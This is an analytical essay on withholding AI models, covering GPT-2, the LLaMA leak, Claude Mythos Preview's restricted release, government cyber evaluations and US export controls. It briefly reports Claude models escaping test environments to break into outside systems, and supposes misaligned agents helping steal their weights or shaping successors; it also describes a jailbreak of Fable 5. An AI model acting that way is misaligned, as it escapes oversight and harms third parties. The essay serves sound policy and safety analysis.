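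On 3 March, a week after the restriction began, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download the weights, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The files spread by BitTorrent, where users copy pieces from each other, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete.

Blumenthal and Hawley thought Meta should have known that this would happen. They asked how many researchers it had approved, and why it hadn't let them use the model through a hosted service instead. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The actual misuse they cited was minor, such as people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they acknowledged that the full extent was not yet known.

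Withholding a model can fail because a rival replicates it or because it leaks. To replicate GPT-2, the Brown students needed a dataset, working code, $50,000 worth of computing and enough skill to avoid Leahy's mistakes. Their success depended on how far ahead OpenAI was. A leak lets anyone download the original model immediately, and this would have been true even if Meta had been ten years ahead of its rivals. Better security can prevent a leak, but it doesn't slow down a competitor that is building its own model.

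The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who hold the weights. If each of 100 approved researchers has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Solaiman and colleagues described this trade-off in 2019. OpenAI let some GPT-2 partners generate text through a secure interface instead of giving them the model.

### Whether the delays were worth it

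Much of the press and Twitter treated OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark now partly agrees. OpenAI had tested how convincing machine-written news was, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

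Clark also suspects that the delay backfired. He thinks people saw OpenAI breaking with the custom of open publication and wanted to prove it wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if it had simply released the model. The full title of the Brown students' post, which ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", gives him some support. But Nvidia was already training a model over five times larger than GPT-2, and it seems unlikely that it did so to prove OpenAI wrong.

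Clark's other criticism is that nobody can control a technology whose price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He roughly estimates that training the model cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. The engineer Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Withholding can't last when costs fall this fast, but a nine-month delay could still have been useful, and OpenAI never claimed that it could keep GPT-2 from the world for good.

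Defenders of the delay say it provided useful time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists what OpenAI hoped to use the time for: testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt. The company and its partners did run bias tests and credibility surveys and work on detection. They learned, among other useful things, that detectors were not good enough to rely on. It is much harder to argue that the delay prevented harm, because if the serious misuse came years later with better systems, there was little for a nine-month delay to prevent.

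The delay had some success in setting a norm. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover also held back their larger models in 2019, and Leahy did not release his. They already took the concern seriously or were willing to be persuaded. The norm did not stop the Brown students, who had considered the same arguments and thought publishing was safer, and it did not stop Stability AI.

OpenAI also had to choose the length of its delay without knowing its lead over other developers. Before the announcement, it didn't know whether or how soon anyone else would publish a similar model, and afterwards it could find out little about how the replication efforts were going. Another weakness is that outside testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises this concern and suggests that a neutral board should decide who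 gets a model early.

### Why these cases say little about dangerous agents

Commentators brought up GPT-2 again in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-2 shows that developers can overestimate a danger, but it was a much weaker model, so that false alarm is not evidence that Mythos Preview is harmless.

GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and LLaMA produced text or pictures only when somebody ran them. They were not agents, and all the harms people feared from them were forms of misuse. These cases therefore can't test the objection that a capable system would get itself deployed.

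These cases also may not show how quickly others would copy a dangerous agent. Two students replicated GPT-2 on borrowed computers, but GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so only a well-funded rival could have trained its equivalent. The students published because they thought it would do more good than harm, and they might have decided differently about a model that had already broken into a company's network.

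The LLaMA leak is more relevant, because copying a file works the same way however dangerous the model is. A stronger model would be harder to run at home, but it would also attract more determined thieves than LLaMA did, and a misaligned agent with access to its own weights might try to help them.

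## Claude Mythos Preview: what withholding achieved and how fast others caught up

Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and said it had no plans to release it to the public. Unlike GPT-2, Mythos Preview is an agent that can carry out long programming tasks by itself. Anthropic also had firmer evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, because it had already seen the model find and exploit security flaws in widely used software.

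For two months, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, in a release called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two newer models: Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which it kept restricted. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after its own staff had begun using that model. The US government later limited the release of Fable 5.

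### Why Anthropic withheld the model

According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a computer. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On CyberGym, a test built from real past vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

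Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit software flaws than about its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. An attacker needs one to make use of a flaw, though a programmer can often repair the flaw without it.

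In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Safeguards are unusually hard to design for security work because the same request can come from someone protecting a network or someone attacking it, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker may also stop the defender. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

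In its April announcement, Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have this level of ability, including some who might not be careful with it. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic therefore accepted the objection that others would build the same thing, and meant to use its lead to repair as much software as possible before they did.

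This resembles Karnofsky's defensive deployment, except that Anthropic did not yet consider the system safe for general use and relied on choosing partners it trusted.

### Project Glasswing

Eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through hosted services, so they could not share its weights as people had shared LLaMA's.

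In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It required each to meet security standards before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

In the May update, Anthropic reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

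Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total, but there are signs that they fixed many. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded in the standard public register. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

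### Finding flaws and fixing them

More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage of the work. First, a Claude model flags a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms sometimes reproduces it, rates its severity and writes a report, but Anthropic has sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

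By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real vulnerabilities and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%.

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its May figures to a security mailing list, so it is possible to compare them with the figures for November:

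| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

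In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low patch rate. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The first explanation no longer accounts for much of the backlog. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports that maintainers already had in May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The real share must be lower, since some patches were for later reports.

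The November figures have other weaknesses. They include flaws found by other Claude models, so they do not measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check and warns that some may be mistaken, so some unpatched reports may not describe real flaws. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not count installations.

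The security company VulnCheck doubts even the official count. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by its researcher Garrity (2026), compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. The ledger also showed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

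If the maintainers are right about severity, Anthropic's totals exaggerate what Project Glasswing achieved, but they also exaggerate how much dangerous work remains.

Companies that repair their own code work faster than volunteers. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, which ran on the already public Claude Opus 4.7. That is more than three times the number of patches known from the open-source programme by November. The vulnerabilities in the two groups may differ considerably in severity, but the comparison suggests that patching was limited more by a shortage of people to check and write patches than by lack of access to the withheld model.

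Anthropic came to a similar view. In June, it said it would gradually shift its help from finding vulnerabilities to reporting and fixing them. By October, it had also widened access to its most capable models. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer of the filters that limit other users.

### How close GPT-5.5 came

The lead that Project Glasswing relied on was short from the start, at least over OpenAI. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

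Each narrow task tests one skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need, from a general technical background to ten or more years in security. The other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to plan and complete a long attack unaided. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it.

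AISI tested both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4% on them. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, but ten attempts are too few to tell from a difference of one which model was better.

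In May, AISI published results for a stronger version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) concluded that the model had gained new abilities within a month. But Epoch AI explains that AISI had first tested an early version, and that the stronger one was the version Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. So the apparent tie in April was between GPT-5.5 and a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

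Even a lead of six completed runs to two, with ten attempts each, is modest evidence by itself. If two equally good models had eight successes between them, Mythos Preview would get six or more of them by chance about one time in twelve. Epoch AI used more evidence, combining about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test the ability to develop exploits, into a single index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

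On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. By the central estimates, OpenAI was four or five months of ordinary progress behind Anthropic's restricted model, though the intervals overlap.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 anyway, with safeguards that it can still tighten. Equally capable open-weight models will arrive later, but they will limit what withholding can do about misuse more firmly, because nobody can tighten the safeguards on a model once its weights are published.

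### Measuring the lead over open-weight models

To measure that lead, AISI gives open and closed models the same tests. It looks for the earlier closed model whose performance is closest to a new open-weight model's, then counts the months between their releases. In its July comparison, models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten at The Last Ones.

The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. For models released between January and September 2025, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests.

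AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges but many narrow tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its estimate probably makes them look slightly further behind than they are. The open models also cost much less. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

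The July estimate is also a limited guide to Mythos Preview because GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before the big advances of April. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight developers would repeat those advances equally fast.

The first evidence suggested that they would take longer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled its weights for publication by 27 July. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

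Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The top American models reached the most serious outcome the benchmark measures on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

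Worryingly, though, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. In early April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real company with decent security would be harder to attack.

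The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the weak scores. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, a method called distillation, the training data would have contained few advanced hacking answers, because Anthropic's filters block them. Withholding an ability would then lengthen Anthropic's lead as well as keep the ability from the public, since rivals cannot copy answers they never see. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that Moonshot relied on distillation.

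### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training and promises the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted an unusual passage in the announcement saying that Moonshot had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights.

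In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level. On one of the ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not need to get round its safeguards.

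Moonshot's precaution may have made the model worse at writing exploits, but it did not stop the model from completing attacks on simulated networks, which often involve other skills.

The result also makes it seem less likely that blocking answers would keep rivals behind for long. If the missing answers did hold Kimi K3 back in July, Moonshot had made up much of the difference by late October by training the same base model further. Anyone who assesses an open-weight model at release may therefore underestimate what others can later train it to do.

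Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Moonshot met its own deadline, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public 211 days later, or just under seven months. That would be a little over eight months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, on 24 February.

However, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. The gap between Mythos 5 in June and the open weights in November is about five months. The seven-month figure for Mythos Preview holds only if a model equal to Mythos 5 is at least equal to Mythos Preview.

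This is a fairly safe assumption for attacks on simulated networks. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks, and it scored 36.7% to Mythos Preview's 29.2% on one benchmark of complete attacks that Epoch AI includes in its index. The assumption is less safe for finding unknown flaws in real software or writing exploits for them. AISI's ranges did not separately measure those abilities, which had worried Anthropic most.

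AISI's successive comparisons now look like this:

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Various | 6–10 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | New ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

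AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

For AI abilities in general, the gap is shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 were about four months behind on its overall index, compared with an average of three months in its earlier estimate. Such figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost half. If so, the four-month gap would be closer to eight months. This criticism applies less to AISI, which wrote its own tests.

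In June, Anthropic forecast that many companies would reach this level between December 2026 and June 2027. The first follower published weights that did so on AISI's ranges about a month before that period began. The forecast may still prove right, because it was about many companies.

### Whether the ability was exceptional

Some security experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated from the beginning. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised organisations not to base any decisions on the claim that the model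 was too dangerous to release until Anthropic published the report it had promised for early July.

Anthropic had a reason to delay the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of its findings, which will let people check later that it didn't invent them after the fact. In the meantime, outsiders can't use the fingerprints to judge how serious the findings are.

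Epoch AI's review in June found that the sceptics had a stronger case on finding flaws than on exploiting them. The security start-up AISLE had shown that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was much better than the earlier tools.

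Both examples have limits. Recognising a flaw that somebody else has already found is easier than searching a large program for one. Other tools had already checked curl, so there may have been few flaws left for any model to find.

The jump in discoveries during Project Glasswing doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic gave its partners a new model and up to $100 million of free use at the same time. Earlier models might also have found far more flaws if someone had spent that much running them. Epoch AI couldn't find a benchmark that separates the two explanations, because no benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

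The evidence about exploits is stronger. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large improvement, well ahead of GPT-5.5, and that some people had missed this because scores on several older benchmarks were close to the maximum. It also thought that the model's skill with exploits made it more useful to defenders. A model that can show a flaw is exploitable raises fewer false alarms, which saves time for the people who check its reports.

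In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic could for a while keep attackers from gaining its ability to turn flaws into working attacks, which attackers need more than defenders do. It could not stop them from looking for flaws, because they could already do that with public models. However, defenders could probably have done much of the searching with public models too, if they had spent as much money on it. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities.

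Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 reached the public without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak support for the conclusion some people draw, that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview sooner. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and on Epoch AI's index it was well behind the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners were using. In April, Anthropic would have been releasing the stronger model before it had safeguards that it trusted.

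Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented. The case that it did some good rests mainly on the large software companies, which had the staff to act on what they found and whose patches reach enormous numbers of people. The case is weaker for open-source software. When Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, Anthropic had sent maintainers more than 4,400 reports for which it knew of no patch.

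Attackers may find the same flaws without seeing those reports. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so others were evidently finding some of the same flaws.

A longer delay would not have cleared the backlog of unpatched flaws by itself. At their summer and autumn pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws waiting in November, even if Anthropic reported no more. Withholding the model for a few more months would have reduced the backlog much less than paying more people to check reports and write patches.

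## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: release limited by the US government

Anthropic itself decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview and to release Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days after that release, the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Early that summer, it also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

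A government, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its territory at once. This could partly answer the objection that rivals will release an equivalent system anyway. In June, however, the US government used its power on only one company's models, for less than three weeks.

### The order of 12 June

President Trump had taken a hands-off approach to AI. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* attributes his change of course that summer to the new models' cybersecurity capabilities. On 2 June, he signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order's aims included reducing burdensome regulation and working with companies to protect computer systems from attack.

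Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop through "democratic institutions". Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed the policy, with some criticism.

The executive order led to a voluntary testing scheme in which companies can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House went through the finished scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. By then, the government had already used a much more forceful measure.

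Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Other Claude models were unaffected.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. The operator of a hosted service can usually tell which country a request comes from but rarely knows the user's nationality.

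The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. American law has long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export, so the mention of people in the United States had precedent. Applying such controls to a commercial AI service was new. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control authority of this kind, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called it "unprecedented".

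Anthropic could obey within hours because it had kept the weights on machines it controlled. No developer could do that with an open-weight model.

### The disputed jailbreak

The directive gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read one program's code and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

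Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden help in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to develop and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

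The administration complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the export controls followed from how Anthropic reacted when officials raised concerns.

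Anthropic was now using a form of the argument that others had used against withholding Mythos Preview, that blocking a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. This is a strong reply for the flaws in the demonstration, since Anthropic had worried less about a model finding flaws than about it exploiting them. But a demonstration shows only what one person got from the model on one occasion, so it can't rule out that the same trick would produce something worse. The account also comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in getting its model back.

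Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It says that in this case the government gave only verbal evidence and no detailed reasons. Anthropic also warned that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers, since no company can yet prevent such jailbreaks completely.

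An official with real evidence of danger might reasonably act first and explain later, because a long public procedure is useless in an emergency and publishing the evidence could teach people the jailbreak. The government still needs a published standard, especially when it has political quarrels with the company concerned. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman". This doesn't show that politics motivated the order, but without a standard, outsiders have no good way to rule out a political motive.

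The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026: *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (webindia123, 2026: *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). Customers began to regain access on 1 July. The government had in effect acted as a licensing authority for Fable 5, although the scheme it was preparing for other models was voluntary.

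### What the government left alone

The order on Fable 5 barred only foreign access, but Americans lost the model too because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, whether they worked on new products or on safety. American employees could still use them, and the order, as Anthropic described it, did not prevent the company from training a successor.

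*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, criticises making the public wait for models that already exist. It cites the government's restriction of GPT-5.6, the Fable order, and Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview as examples, but gives no date or legal basis for the GPT-5.6 restriction. According to the post, the Fable order may have delayed some internal use but did not delay development.

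The post's main argument is that government review before public release may come too late, because a company first uses a new model internally, where it may help to build a stronger one. If the first model is misaligned and does most of the research, it can shape its successor's aims before the government examines the successor. Delaying public release also leaves outsiders further behind what the company has, so they have less chance to notice the danger or study it. The post recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too.

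This objection to the Fable order is weaker than it may seem, because the government was worried about hacking, and the author concedes that delay helps prevent misuse in the near term, though its longer-term effects are less clear. They also acknowledge that public release has a serious drawback, because rivals can use a released model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. Even so, they consider the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos Preview quite low, and tentatively believe that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The post is most persuasive about future models that can do AI research by themselves, because an order that covers only customers would let the developer keep using such a model internally, where it could do the most to shape later systems.

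### What a government can secure

A government can meet several of the conditions for successful withholding more easily than a company can. It can require tests by people who don't profit from the release. It can set security standards for stored weights and prosecute people who steal them. It can also pay for the work that a delay is supposed to allow, such as patching the open-source software whose maintainers had fallen far behind.

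A government's biggest advantage over a company acting alone is that it can also stop the company's domestic rivals. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, a government that stops six of them cuts the chance of a release from 40% to 19%. A company that withholds its own system stops only one of the ten.

The government did not use this advantage in the Fable order. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws, stayed on the market. A rule that applied equally to every American model of a given ability would have been fairer to Anthropic and made it harder for its customers to get the same help from an American competitor.

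But such a rule would make the government's own mistakes more harmful. When a single company is overcautious, people can turn to a domestic rival. If a government wrongly blocks every developer in the country, people there have to use foreign models or wait until the government changes its mind. Defenders can lose access too. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to chosen users, and all of them lost it in June, although the order did not affect the older Mythos Preview.

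No American order could stop developers abroad from building an equivalent model. The export controls could at most slow them down by preventing them from collecting Fable 5's answers for distillation, and Fable 5 had already been public for three days. The controls did not affect models whose weights were already available. The Free Beacon article reports that Chinese hackers have used a program built on an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites. This example shows the limits of export controls, though the article itself argues against proposals for an AI pause, which it warns would let other countries overtake America's leading companies.

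The 18-day order was too short to reduce Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers by much. Open weights comparable to Mythos 5 were released five months after it, and the order lasted roughly an eighth of that time. The order may have done more harm to customers' confidence. A foreign business that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model one Friday evening without warning, which is a good reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model that no government can switch off.

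It is hard to tell from overall usage whether customers acted on that reason. Two strong Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in June and July and would probably have attracted users even without the US restrictions. They were also much cheaper to run than the best American models. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so they did not need a Chinese replacement. A sudden move to Chinese models just after 12 June, mainly among Anthropic's foreign customers, would be better evidence of a link.

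### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September, the administration had returned to self-regulation. On the 29th, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

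- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

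The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The part about hacking followed several incidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their tests. Limits on foreign customers would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened while the developers were testing their own models.

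The Accord covers models before their release. Its first layer applies "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This is broader than the June order, which mentioned only who could use two finished models. Whether "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff is less clear. A trained model in storage might fall outside both terms, although someone could still steal its weights.

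None of the four layers specifies when a company should withhold a model or stop training one. The Seoul pledge of 2024 at least did so for extreme cases. Under the Accord, a company could monitor a dangerous model carefully, report the results to its board and release it anyway if it considered the problems fixed.

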